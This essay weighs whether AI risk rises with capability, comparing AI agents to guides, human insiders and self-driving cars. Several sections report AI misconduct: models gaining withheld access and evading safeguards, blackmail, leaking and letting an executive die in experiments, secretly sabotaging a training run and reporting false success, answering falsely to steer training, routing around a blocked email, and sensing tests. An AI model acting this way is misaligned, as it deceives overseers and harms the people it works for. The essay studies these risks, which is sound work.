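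We can't estimate a new model's risk by multiplying the old model's risk when the old model couldn't cause the harm. In outside tests, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert more than ten hours. If earlier models couldn't carry out such an attack, their expected harm from it was zero, however badly they behaved. Any chance that the new model carries one out without permission would then increase the expected harm.

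This also means a model can appear safer while its expected harm rises. Suppose the hospital's old agent destroys $1,000 worth of data in one task out of 100, for an expected loss of $10 per task. The new agent does this in one task out of 1,000, but on each task it also has a one-in-a-million chance of shutting down the whole network, at a cost of $20 million. Its expected loss is $1 + $20 = $21 per task. Over 10,000 tasks, the staff would see about 10 small accidents instead of 100 and would have a 99% chance of never seeing the network fail, so they might well conclude that the new agent needed less supervision.

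Anthropic has also used capability to argue that a new model adds little risk. In July 2026, it noted that Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Fable 5, which it had rated as very low risk, and showed no new worrying tendencies. The argument is reasonable if people use the two models in similar ways and the older model's rating was right. The following month, however, Anthropic raised its overall rating for misalignment risk to "low".

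### Who chooses the harder climb

A guide's clients choose to attempt harder climbs when they could stay on easier ones. Likewise, the hospital could give its new agent only the old agent's tasks and permissions, so some of the added risk comes from a human decision.

Suppose the agent's greater skill multiplies the harm per failure by 1.5 and its wider permissions multiply it by 2, which together give the threefold rise. If the hospital had kept the old permissions, expected harm per task would have fallen by a quarter, to 1/2 × 1.5 = 0.75 times its earlier level. Because the hospital widened them, expected harm rises by half, to 1/2 × 3 = 1.5 times that level.

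Anthropic let its own employees use Mythos Preview broadly, often with more access and less supervision than earlier models had. But it didn't release the model to the public, largely because of the model's hacking ability. It also urged its partners not to use the model where reckless actions could do damage that was hard to reverse.

Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, call the guide analogy faulty because it makes the risk look like a voluntary choice by adventurers. They think most people are more like passengers on a plane, with AI as the engine. They are right that the people at risk often have no say. The hospital's patients don't decide which permissions its agent gets, and many will never know it has one. But somebody at the hospital does decide and could refuse, so the objection is stronger as a complaint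 about who decides than as an argument that the risk is unavoidable.

A better reason to doubt that people can decline the risk is that the model may not stay within its permissions. Early versions of Mythos Preview searched for passwords and sometimes gained access that Anthropic had deliberately withheld. For its most autonomous internal work, the company uses either a restricted environment or a program that blocks suspicious actions. In its April risk update, Anthropic thought the model could probably get around at least one of these safeguards. A model that can do this may expose people to risks they have already refused.

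Refusing wider permissions also makes Mythos Preview less useful. The model is valuable partly because it can work for hours without help, and a company that makes an employee approve every step loses much of that value. If competitors are less cautious, the company will be under pressure to relax the limits, especially after months without a serious accident.

### When capability makes a system safer

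Experience also helps a guide on an easy climb. Someone who can read the weather will turn back before a storm, and someone who knows several routes can avoid a dangerous slope. An AI model's skill can prevent harm in similar ways.

A stronger model may find a safe way to finish a task when a weaker one might break something or give up. The simulated tasks give some evidence of this. Mythos Preview did something destructive in only 0.3% of them and gave up too soon in another 0.5%, so it wasn't avoiding damage just by refusing to work.

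In a separate set of more than 100 coding tasks, it scored higher than Opus 4.6 on every kind of behaviour Anthropic measured, including following instructions, avoiding irreversible actions and checking its work. It consistently read files before editing them, tried changes before applying them, and reviewed the results before reporting that it was done. It also kept track of requests with several parts and pointed out requirements it couldn't meet. These habits prevent both honest and reckless mistakes.

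Better judgment may also reduce misuse. In Anthropic's tests, the model helped with harmful requests less than half as often as Opus 4.6 did, without refusing more legitimate requests. Anthropic thinks the general improvement in the model's behaviour came partly from changes in training and partly from the model's "increased capacity for discernment".

In *Claude Mythos*, Zvi discusses a stronger version of this idea from the online commentator Janus, who argues that a sufficiently intelligent model can recognise bad intentions and help only people with good ones. Zvi sees some value in this but points out that a criminal can split a harmful project into innocent-looking requests, and that the person making the request may have been fooled.

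Anthropic ran most of these tests itself, and the tests don't separate the effects of capability from those of training. The final version of Mythos Preview behaved better than the early ones after Anthropic changed how it trained the model, and greater capability is probably not the main reason for the improvement.

Comparisons with later models also suggest that behaviour and capability can change separately. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 had a similar profile to Mythos Preview on most alignment measures, but Opus 4.8 was apparently much worse at hacking. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 scored far ahead of Opus 4.8 on tests such as developing attacks, but only modestly ahead of Mythos Preview. If the hospital could get the same good behaviour from a model much less able to break into its network, it should probably choose that model for any job both could do well.

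Greater ability didn't prevent Mythos 5 from showing severe misalignment in its later break-ins, so developers can't count on capability to improve behaviour. When Anthropic simulated similar conditions, its successor, Mythos 5.1, was much less likely to do something severely harmful, yet Anthropic found that it matched or exceeded Mythos 5 at cybersecurity. Developers can therefore make a model behave better without making it less capable.

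Good test results may partly reflect capability. Zvi quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compares Mythos Preview to a brilliant candidate in imperial China's civil service exams. The candidate would write excellent essays on Confucian ethics, but these would mainly show an ability to predict what the examiners wanted. The comparison has some support, since Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in 29% of one set of transcripts.

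If Yudkowsky is right, the break-even calculation uses the wrong failure rate. Suppose failures fall from 10 per 10,000 tasks to 5 in tests, but only to 8 in real work. If harm per failure triples, expected harm per task is 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 times what it was, instead of the 1.5 times calculated from the test results.

Records of real work partly address the concern that a model may behave well because it suspects a test, since it has less reason to suspect one during real work. Anthropic's monitoring found clear cover-ups by early versions in fewer than one in a million coding sessions, and none by the final version. These results are reassuring only if the monitoring would have caught most cover-ups.

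### Why the risk may keep rising

In Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?*, Ryan Greenblatt argues that several parts of the risk will grow together. He expects people to use more capable systems more widely and give them greater access. He also expects those systems to be better at sabotaging research while appearing to do their jobs, escaping human control, and gaining power after escaping.

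These points extend Anthropic's reasons for thinking Mythos Preview was riskier. Greenblatt adds that more capable systems are more likely to be severely misaligned. He expects them to do more reasoning that people can't read, which would make it easier for a system to deceive its developers without being caught in training or testing. He also expects more of their ability to come from training on long tasks, which he thinks makes misalignment more likely.

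Everyday behaviour could improve even in a system that was deceiving its developers, because such a system would have good reason to behave well most of the time. Anthropic found an early version of Mythos Preview substantially better at reasoning without writing anything down, which made hidden planning more plausible. But the company's risk update reported that Mythos Preview was worse than Opus 4.6 at keeping a password secret through a long conversation, and a model that can't keep a password secret would probably struggle to hide a complicated plan.

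Risk can rise very quickly when several factors rise together. Suppose the chance that a system is severely misaligned, the chance that it gets an opportunity to do serious harm, and the chance that it succeeds all triple. The risk is then 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 times what it was.

Greenblatt gives his own guesses about how large the risk could become. He expresses them as the chance of an AI takeover that would be equally bad:

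- 0.25% for AI that makes AI research three times as fast
- 5% for AI that makes it ten times as fast
- 25% for AI just capable enough to automate that research fully

Greenblatt made these estimates assuming that the developer makes no special effort to deal with severe misalignment that isn't obvious. They are personal judgments, which he calls very uncertain, and they depend heavily on details of systems that didn't exist at the time. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview didn't compress two years of AI progress into one, so by its account the model was below even the lowest of these levels.

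Greenblatt's estimate of the risk is 100 times higher for AI that automates research than for AI that triples its speed. This increase is more informative than any single figure. If he is roughly right, better behaviour and stronger safeguards would together have to reduce the risk by a factor of 100 just to keep it at 0.25%.

Anthropic reached a similar conclusion in its April risk update. It said a much more capable model with the same observed tendencies as Mythos Preview would probably be riskier, so measures to reduce risk have to improve faster as capability grows.

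Showing that newer models' behaviour has improved enough to offset their greater capability may be even harder than achieving the improvement. Suppose that, at a constant failure rate, greater harm per failure and heavier use together triple the expected harm with each new model. To keep expected harm the same, the failure rate has to fall by two-thirds each time, so a rate of 1 in 1,000 would have to reach 1 in 243,000 after five new models. To be 95% confident that it had, a tester would need about 730,000 independent trials without a failure, up from about 3,000 for the original rate. Those trials would also have to resemble the longer and harder tasks that people give the newer model, and Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview fell short in this respect.

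## The comparison with human agents

Before giving a new system administrator the passwords, a hospital checks references and perhaps restricts access for the first few months. It does not require 730,000 trials without a fault. Hardly anyone worries that the administrator will erase every patient record, although the administrator could still do so.

Some people think we should judge capable AI the way we judge capable people. Most adults could kill someone if they wanted to. A surgeon could do it with little risk of detection, and a pilot could kill hundreds of people at once. We let them work because we mostly know what they want and can mostly foresee what they will do. Their skill is the reason we hire them, and it is very little evidence of whether they will do harm. On this argument, an AI system as capable as a good professional need not pose more risk than the professional does.

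The argument is right that ability alone is a poor guide to danger, since surgeons could kill their patients and we still let them operate. But it relies on the assumption that whatever makes people trustworthy also works on AI. Much of that trust depends on the laws, habits and physical limits that surround people, and not all of these apply to AI.

### What the trust rests on

People can often guess how a colleague will behave because they would behave in much the same way. Most people dislike hurting others, and those with the skill to do great damage usually have good reasons not to. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggests that the ability and the motive to do such damage may even be negatively correlated, because someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career and a lot to lose.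 There are exceptions, such as Bruce Ivins, a biodefence researcher who seems to have been behind the anthrax attacks of 2001.

This shared psychology partly carries over to AI. Models learn from human writing, and Amodei thinks they pick up many humanlike motivations from it, so guesses based on human behaviour will often be right. Such guesses are least reliable in strange situations. Few human security testers would have concluded, as Mythos 5 apparently did, that the real internet was a simulation. The link between skill and having a lot to lose doesn't carry over at all. A model has no career to protect, and people with neither training nor self-control can use its skill.

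An experienced surgeon's long record belongs to one person, whose character changes slowly. A model can gain more experience in a week than a surgeon does in a lifetime, but its developer may replace it within months, and the old model's record is only indirect evidence about the new one.

Employers also screen people for sensitive jobs. In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) describe how the US government assesses people against common guidelines before giving them access to secrets, keeps vetting them afterwards, and monitors what they do on classified networks. Most of these rules refer to "a person" or to "personnel", so they may not cover AI models. Models already work on classified networks, and the military's GenAI.mil platform has more than 1.3 million users. Models have no equivalent of some things vetters look for in people, such as debts,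 so Pistillo and colleagues recommend testing each model in the setting where it will work, then monitoring it continuously. Screening can fail with people too. Robert Hanssen, a senior FBI official, passed secrets to Moscow for about two decades.

Of the checks on human agents, legal punishment applies least well to AI models. A court can't imprison a model, and the company pays any fine. A fine gives the company a reason to be careful, but it doesn't deter the model unless training has taught the model to care. The closest equivalent to a personal threat is the threat of shutdown or replacement, which prompted some of the worst behaviour in the experiments described below.

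People also work slowly and can't be copied. A dishonest clerk has to sleep and can read only so many emails in a day. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models says that because Claude talks with so many people at once, nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. A company can limit how many copies of an AI system it runs and how fast they act, but it would then lose much of what it is paying for.

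### One worker and a billion sessions

Suppose an administrator does something seriously harmful once in a million work sessions. At 10 sessions a day and 250 days a year, a 40-year career contains 100,000 sessions. There is then about a 90% chance that the administrator retires without ever doing it, which would satisfy most employers. But if a model has the same rate and works a billion sessions, the expected number of harmful acts is

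1,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1,000

Both numbers are realistic. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* reports that Anthropic's monitoring found clearly dishonest behaviour in fewer than two in a million completions (0.0002%). The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a search through nearly half a billion records. At a rate of one in a million, that many records would contain about 481 harmful acts.

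The model carries the same risk per session as the people it replaces. Ten thousand administrators would also work a billion sessions over their careers and do about 1,000 harmful things. But their acts would be spread over 40 years and have many different causes, while the model might do all of its damage within months and from a single cause, and its copies could fail together.

A single cause also makes repair easier. If the developer finds the fault after the tenth harmful act and fixes it in every copy, the fix prevents the other 990, whereas dismissing one dishonest administrator does not stop the others. This advantage disappears if the first harmful act is irreversible.

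The argument from human trust therefore holds only if AI systems have human-level ability and behaviour in each session, and people either limit the number of sessions or find and fix faults quickly enough to offset a large number of them.

### The blackmail experiments

Comparing AI with employees can also make people more worried about it. Security specialists use the term "insider" for someone who has authorised access and may misuse it. In June 2025, Anthropic published a study that tested whether AI models could become insider threats. Anthropic used the term "agentic misalignment" for a model acting against its company's interests to preserve itself or to do what it thinks it should.

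VentureBeat reported that the researchers placed 16 models from several developers in simulated companies and let them read and send email. In the best-known scenario, the model learned from emails that it would be shut down at 5 p.m. that day and that an executive was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

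In another scenario, the models worked for a military contractor whose new direction conflicted with their assigned goals. All 16 leaked confidential documents at least some of the time, even when nobody threatened to replace them. In a third scenario, an executive was trapped in a server room, and most of the models cancelled the emergency alert in at least some runs and let the executive die.

Telling the models not to endanger people or use personal affairs as leverage reduced blackmail from 96% to 37%. An employer would be alarmed if a third of its staff ignored a rule like that. The study didn't put any human employees through the same test, so its rates can't show whether models are more dangerous insiders than people would be in the same position.

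The scenarios were also highly artificial. Nolan (2025), in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, quotes the researchers as saying they "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm". They called the server-room scenario "extremely contrived". Summerfield and colleagues add that the blackmail story put strong pressure on the model and provides little evidence of how often such behaviour would occur in real work. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) makes the same criticism of experiments on scheming in general. When the blackmail study came out, its researchers had not seen this behaviour in real use.

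When the researchers asked Claude to judge whether the situation was real, it blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs it judged real and 6.5% of those it judged a test. This suggests that the models did not blackmail people only because they recognised a piece of fiction. If they had, the results would matter much less. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because Claude sorted the runs itself, and the runs it judged real may have differed in other ways.

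Amodei responds differently to critics who say such experiments entrap the model, arguing that ordinary training may contain similar traps that developers will recognise only afterwards. In one experiment that used Anthropic's real training environments, Claude cheated after being told not to, apparently concluded that it was a "bad person", and then behaved badly in other ways. The possibility of such hidden traps is a good reason to run contrived tests, but a 96% rate in one of them is still not a forecast.

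### The 2026 update

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, tested newer models in four new scenarios. An automated auditor played the other characters in most of them, and each model went through each of those scenarios 20 times.

In the first, the model ran experiments for an AI company and had objected to a training run that would remove parts of another model linked to introspection. After its managers overruled it, Gemini 3.1 Pro often secretly sabotaged the run. In one case it replaced the data the run needed with zeros, so the run appeared normal but changed nothing, and then reported success. It admitted this when the project leader asked directly.

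In the second, a startup founder asked the model to help close the company and hide a $35,000 payment to himself. Some models altered the records for him. Others used his laptop to warn the investors without telling him.

The third was a grading task. The model read transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and had to say whether Sonnet had followed the instruction. The right answer was always no, but the researchers said they would use this answer to train future models not to refuse.

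In the fourth, the model worked for an AI company that was about to publish a misleading safety result, and managers told the model to drop the matter.

| Situation | Behaviour counted | Example of a high rate | Example of a low rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training run | Secretly sabotaged it | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 11 of 20 | Opus 4.8, 0 of 20 |
| Founder's fraud | Altered company records | DeepSeek V4, 20 of 20 | Sonnet 4.6, 0 of 20 |
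| Grading | Gave the wrong answer | Mythos Preview, 86% | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 1% |
| Misleading safety result | Sent confidential information outside | Opus 4.7, 3 of 20 | GPT-5.5, 0 of 20 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the worst saboteur but the most accurate of these graders. Sonnet 4.6 never altered the founder's records but gave the wrong answer 82% of the time when grading. One scenario is therefore not enough to judge whether a model is a trustworthy employee.

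The grading results are the most informative because the researchers could change one sentence and keep the rest the same. When they said that future models would learn to avoid the opposite answer, Mythos Preview's error rate fell from 86% to 17%, and Opus 4.8's fell from 74% to 3%. These models were evidently choosing answers partly for their effect on training. Giving models an explicit option to decline helped a lot, but Sonnet 4.6 still gave the wrong answer 27% of the time.

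An employee who falsifies a report to protect a principle is a familiar kind of insider. Pistillo and colleagues point out that the US definition of insider risk covers such cases, because it counts harm even when the insider believes the action is right. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) calls the comparison between AI agents and human insiders "precise". It argues that the most dangerous insiders sincerely hold a slightly wrong version of their organisation's goals, so they pass audits and do good work until something unusual happens. That describes the graders well, but "precise" is too strong for a comparison that leaves out punishment, speed and number. The survey also claims that no test before release can detect such an agent, but this follows only from defining the agent as one that behaves well in tests.

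A model can also work through people. In one run, company leaders reviewed Opus 4.5's concerns about the safety result and told it to stand down. The model later tried to email outside auditors, but the system blocked the message. It then gave an anxious junior employee the evidence and helped her write a post for a private channel shared with other AI companies. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) compared a safety case for a scheming AI with British guidance on human insiders and found that the safety case had not considered that the AI might influence employees, make a malicious employee more skilled, or open the company's systems to an outsider.

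The rates in the table call for the same caution as the earlier ones. Lynch and colleagues were looking for failures and adjusted their scenarios to the models they were working with, so they may have missed versions in which other models would have misbehaved. Twenty runs is also a small sample. A model that misbehaved 10% of the time would have a 12% chance of getting through all twenty without misbehaving.

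### A country of geniuses

Amodei's essay compares advanced AI to the population of a country. He imagines that 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appear somewhere in the world in about 2027. They can think and act ten times as fast as anyone else. He then asks what a national security adviser should worry about, and begins with the country's "intentions and goals", such as whether it is hostile or shares our values.

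This comparison helps show why trust in one employee doesn't extend to 50 million fast ones. But like the earlier comparisons between states, it treats a population as if it had one will. Countries have governments that make decisions for everyone, while a group of AI agents may have no equivalent. Amodei says that the copies could work separately or together, and that their motives might range from obedient to very strange. In the attack on Hugging Face, many agents took part and others did not, so the group had no single intention.

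A population of copies could still be more united than any country. Suppose one person in 10,000 would try to do catastrophic harm if able to. Among 50 million unrelated people, that is 5,000, and the others would probably stop them. If the 50 million are copies of one model, the same odds could mean a 1 in 10,000 chance that nearly all of them would try. Each could act on the same aim without contacting the others. Amodei doubts, for a similar reason, that good AI systems will always keep bad ones in check. He argues that developers use similar training methods, which may fail in similar ways.

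Amodei rejects the idea that the country has a fixed goal, although the picture makes this easy to assume. He thinks models learn many possible characters from human writing and that later training selects among them. If so, the adviser should ask what conditions would bring out a dangerous character, and whether many copies would meet those conditions at once.

He also considers a country with no aims of its own, whose geniuses work for anyone who hires them. The adviser would then have to worry about the customers' intentions. Society relies on most experts refusing to help a murderer, and it would lose that protection if the geniuses followed every order.

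### Mistakes people wouldn't make

People trust professionals partly because they know roughly how professionals go wrong. Schneier and Sanders (2025) argue in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* that this knowledge doesn't transfer well to language models.

People tend to make mistakes at the edge of what they know. Their mistakes cluster, become more common when they are tired, and often come with an admission of ignorance. Someone who is bad at calculus will probably get several calculus questions wrong, and will admit to being bad at it if asked. According to this account, a language model may be as likely to say that cabbages eat goats as to get a calculus question wrong, and it will sound equally sure of both.

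Many safeguards depend on the way people tend to make errors. Casinos rotate dealers because people get careless after doing one task for too long, but replacing one copy of a model with another does not remove a flaw they share. Reviewers often save time by checking only the difficult cases. If an employee makes 10 errors in 1,000 cases, and 8 of them are among the 100 hardest, checking those 100 would find 8 errors. If a model also makes 10 errors, but they are spread evenly across the cases, the same check would find one on average.

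Other safeguards work no matter who or what made the mistake. Hospital staff count the instruments after an operation, and the count will reveal a missing clamp whether a person or a robot left it behind. For AI, checks on the result are therefore usually better than checks based on when a person would make a mistake.

Schneier and Sanders also describe similarities between models and people. Rewording a question can change a model's answer, and opinion pollsters have the same problem with people. Some tricks that persuade models to break rules, such as pretending to be someone else, also work on people, but others would hardly fool a person. For example, one group of researchers got a model to answer dangerous questions by drawing the key words as pictures made of keyboard characters.

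Models make far fewer absurd mistakes now than when their article appeared in January 2025. The claim that errors are spread evenly across subjects was probably always too strong, since models generally do worse on harder tasks. Their point about confidence has held up better, as the discrimination scores from Rabanser and colleagues showed.

### What no employer can do to an employee

AI has some advantages over people in earning trust. An employer sees a job applicant for a few hours, while a developer can run the same model through thousands of situations and start each one with a clean memory. To be 95% confident that a harmful act happens less than once in a million sessions, a tester needs about three million sessions without one. A human administrator who handles 100,000 sessions in a career would need 30 careers to complete that many. A developer can run the tests in parallel, but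 still has to make them realistic.

Investigators can also return a model to the moment before it did something wrong, change one detail, and see whether it acts differently. Anthropic did this after the break-ins, and Lynch and colleagues did something similar when they changed one sentence in the grading task. Investigators can't rerun a person's decision this way, for example to test whether a different email would have kept an accountant from committing fraud.

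Developers can also look inside the model. Amodei compares this to opening a watch that keeps good time and finding a part that will soon break. Researchers can already identify some of the concepts a model is using and turn them up or down, which would be neither possible nor acceptable with an employee.

They can then change the model's training. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail tests, whereas Opus 4 resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time. The details suggest that the improvement came from more than rehearsing the right answer. In one set of experiments, training on examples of good behaviour in similar situations reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%, but adding the reasons for behaving well reduced it to 3%. A much smaller set of examples, in which the model advised people facing ethical dilemmas,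 worked just as well despite being quite unlike the test.

Some of the improvement on the blackmail tests may have come from models recognising that they were being tested. Anthropic chose not to publish full results for Haiku 4.5 because the model often said it was being tested. Lynch and colleagues report that when researchers suppressed the internal signs of this awareness in Sonnet 4.5, its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%, so the behaviour had become much rarer but hadn't disappeared. Later Claude models that never blackmailed anyone in the tests also did badly on the grading task, so training one kind of misconduct out of a model doesn't make it trustworthy in general.

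These advantages belong mostly to the developer. The hospital can test its agent on made-up records and read its logs, but it usually can't inspect the model's internal activity or retrain it. The hospital depends on the developer much as it depends on the medical school that trained its surgeons, except that the developer can change the agent after the hospital has started using it.

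## The comparison with vehicles

The hospital's ambulances can kill people too, but a background check only makes sense for a person. For an ambulance, the hospital checks the driver's licence and has a mechanic look at the brakes. People use background checks and vehicle checks as models for AI, and the two lead to different conclusions.

Some people compare AI to a vehicle, a dangerous tool whose risk depends on the driver. In July 2016, a man drove a 19-tonne lorry into a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people. The same lorry, with the same weight and top speed, could have been delivering furniture that evening. People who make this comparison conclude that we should worry mainly about AI's users.

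The comparison can also treat the vehicle as an agent. A self-driving car chooses when to brake and turn, so there is no driver to assess. Regulators look at how it behaves on the road, and nobody asks about its motives. People who compare AI to a self-driving car conclude that we should judge AI by its record.

The hospital's agent could fit either comparison. If a criminal uses it to steal records, it is a tool, and the hospital can learn little about that danger from how well the agent has worked unsupervised. If the agent deletes the backups on its own, vetting the staff won't prevent it.

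In the Nice attack, the vehicle mattered as well as the driver, because the man would have killed far fewer people with a bicycle. Cities couldn't find out what every driver intended, so many put up barriers around crowded places. In December 2016, another attacker drove a lorry into a Christmas market in Berlin. German newspapers reported that it stopped after 70 to 80 metres because its automatic brakes had detected a collision. Engineers had designed those brakes to prevent accidents, and the brakes worked without any information about what the driver wanted. Limits on an AI agent's access can also work without information about what the agent intends.

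The choice of comparison can affect policy. In the 2023 review *AI is Like…*, the legal scholar Matthijs Maas collected 55 analogies for AI. He argues that analogies influence which technologies people develop, how researchers study them, what reaches the political agenda, and how lawmakers and courts respond. He also warns against adopting an analogy without examining it.

California Insider's *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* reports that the state's new rules let the police cite a company when its driverless vehicle commits a moving violation. The rules treat the car as an agent that the company answers for. Treating AI as a tool leads instead to licences for users and penalties for misuse, with less attention to the developer, so a developer facing a lawsuit has an obvious reason to prefer the comparison with a tool.

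### Risk ratings without motives

Car engineers have a standard way to assess danger that doesn't involve intention. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronic systems in road vehicles, has them rate each hazard on three scales:

- severity, from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (injuries that may well be fatal)
- exposure, from E0 to E4, which is how often the car is in a situation where the fault could hurt someone (E4 means more than about a tenth of driving time)
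- controllability, from C0 to C3, which is how easily the driver or other people could avoid the harm (at C1, at least 99% of drivers could, and at C3, fewer than 90%)

The ratings determine how strict the safety requirements are, from level A to level D. If none of the ratings is zero, engineers can find the level by adding the three numbers. A total of 7 gives A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D. Below 7, ordinary quality control is enough. The scales leave out how often the fault occurs, because the level is meant to set how hard the manufacturer must work to prevent it.

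Suppose a fault makes a car's steering pull to one side at speed. It could kill someone (S3), and cars often travel at speed (E4). If almost any driver could correct the steering (C1), the total is 3 + 4 + 1 = 8, or level B. In a car with nobody at the wheel, the same fault is rated C3 and the total is 10, so the strictest requirements apply. A hospital could use the same reasoning to demand more of an agent when nobody reviews its work.

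ISO 26262 covers only malfunctions. A car that works as designed but fails to recognize that a lane is closed comes under another standard, ISO 21448, and hacking comes under a third, ISO/SAE 21434. The industry separates harms by cause, much as Anthropic separates misalignment from honest mistakes. But a carmaker has to deal with all three causes.

The exposure rating also assumes that dangerous situations arise independently of the fault. This is reasonable for a steering motor, whose chance of failing doesn't depend on how busy the road is, but less reasonable for an AI agent that can choose when to act.

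### Where 275 million miles comes from

A rating of this kind helps engineers design a car, but it doesn't show how safe the finished car is. *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), calculates how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they are no deadlier than human drivers.

In 2013, crashes on American roads killed 32,719 people, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. The chance of a death in any one mile was therefore about F = 0.0000000109, and the chance of no death was R = 1 − F. If each mile is independent, the chance of driving n miles without a death is Rⁿ.

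To have 95% confidence, we want n to be large enough that a fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of getting that far without a death. So

Rⁿ = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ −2.996 ÷ −0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

For a very small F, this is almost exactly 3 ÷ F. The same rule produced the 730,000 trials needed to test an AI model for a fault that occurs once in 243,000 tasks.

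A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover this distance. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two would raise it to about 578 million. It takes much longer to show that the cars are somewhat better than people, but much less time to learn about injuries and crashes:

| What the fleet has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
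|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than human drivers', with none during the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
| Rate 20% lower than human drivers' | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles | 65 million miles |

The second row assumes that the cars really are 20% better and that the test should have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If they were only 5% better, showing that they caused fewer deaths would take 215 billion miles.

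### Waymo's record

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, has come close to the first of these distances. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, mostly in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles.

Waymo still can't claim to have passed the test, because people have died in crashes involving its cars. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a group of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, killing a man. In September 2025, a motorcyclist died in Tempe, Arizona. A Waymo spokesperson quoted by Boing Boing (2025) said that the motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo that was yielding to a pedestrian, and that another vehicle then hit the rider and drove away. In August 2026, after the period Waymo analysed, a car in Dallas hit a man and sent him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to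 CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026).

According to these accounts, the Waymo didn't start any of the three crashes. But the human rate of 1.09 counts every death, whoever was to blame, so leaving these deaths out would make the comparison unfair. Counting them would also be somewhat unfair to Waymo, because the national rate divides deaths by the miles driven by all vehicles, whereas each death would count in full against Waymo even when most of the vehicles in the crash belonged to other people. The national rate also includes freeways and country roads. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough for a separate comparison of deaths.

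The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Waymo counts every crash in which anyone was hurt, regardless of fault. It had about 180 of these, 82% fewer than the roughly 1,020 that average human drivers would have had over the same distance. It had about 3 crashes that caused serious injury or death, 95% fewer than the roughly 58 that human drivers would have had.

The estimates for human drivers are the part most open to question. Waymo bases them on police records of passenger vehicle crashes on ordinary streets in the same areas, giving more weight to the places where its own cars drive most. It then adjusts for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. This adjustment makes Waymo look better, but removing it would only reduce the 82% to about 74%.

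The comparison doesn't adjust for the time of day, although crashes are more common late at night. It also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it doesn't show how Waymo compares with careful, sober drivers. And it combines results from many versions of the software. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, argues that this makes it hard to draw firm conclusions about today's cars. Waymo replies that most of its miles are recent and that splitting them by software version would leave too few to analyse.

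The details of the crashes make the result more believable. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, while human drivers would have had about 404. The reduction was smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 against 169. In many of these, another driver probably ran into the Waymo, since an outside study found that Waymo's cars rarely hit the car in front.

That study came from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read reports of 736 crashes involving several companies' self-driving vehicles between 2021 and 2024. Companies had to report even bumps that most drivers would ignore, so they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. They then compared Waymo's driverless crashes with police records for human drivers.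 Waymo's cars hit another vehicle from behind 91% less often than human drivers did, and other vehicles hit them from behind 40% less often.

Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68% fewer crashes that a person would have reported and 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The injury figure is very close to Waymo's own, although the researchers used a different method. The rate of reportable crashes was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little.

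Insurance claims show a similar pattern. Waymo cites a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, that found 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers in general and 90% fewer than for people driving newer cars. The difference therefore isn't mainly due to Waymo's cars being newer.

Neither study is completely independent, since Swiss Re worked with Waymo and IIHS relied on mileage that Waymo supplied. But their results agree well enough that Waymo's cars very likely injure fewer people per mile on city streets than human drivers do. The results don't show that self-driving cars in general are safer, because other companies don't publish enough mileage to calculate their crash rates.

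### Driving into construction zones

None of these comparisons included freeways, where Waymo has had more trouble. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction area on a freeway near Burlingame, California, on November 5, 2026. In a separate incident in San Francisco, a Waymo tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic.

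On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety", although there were no injuries or collisions. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in every city.

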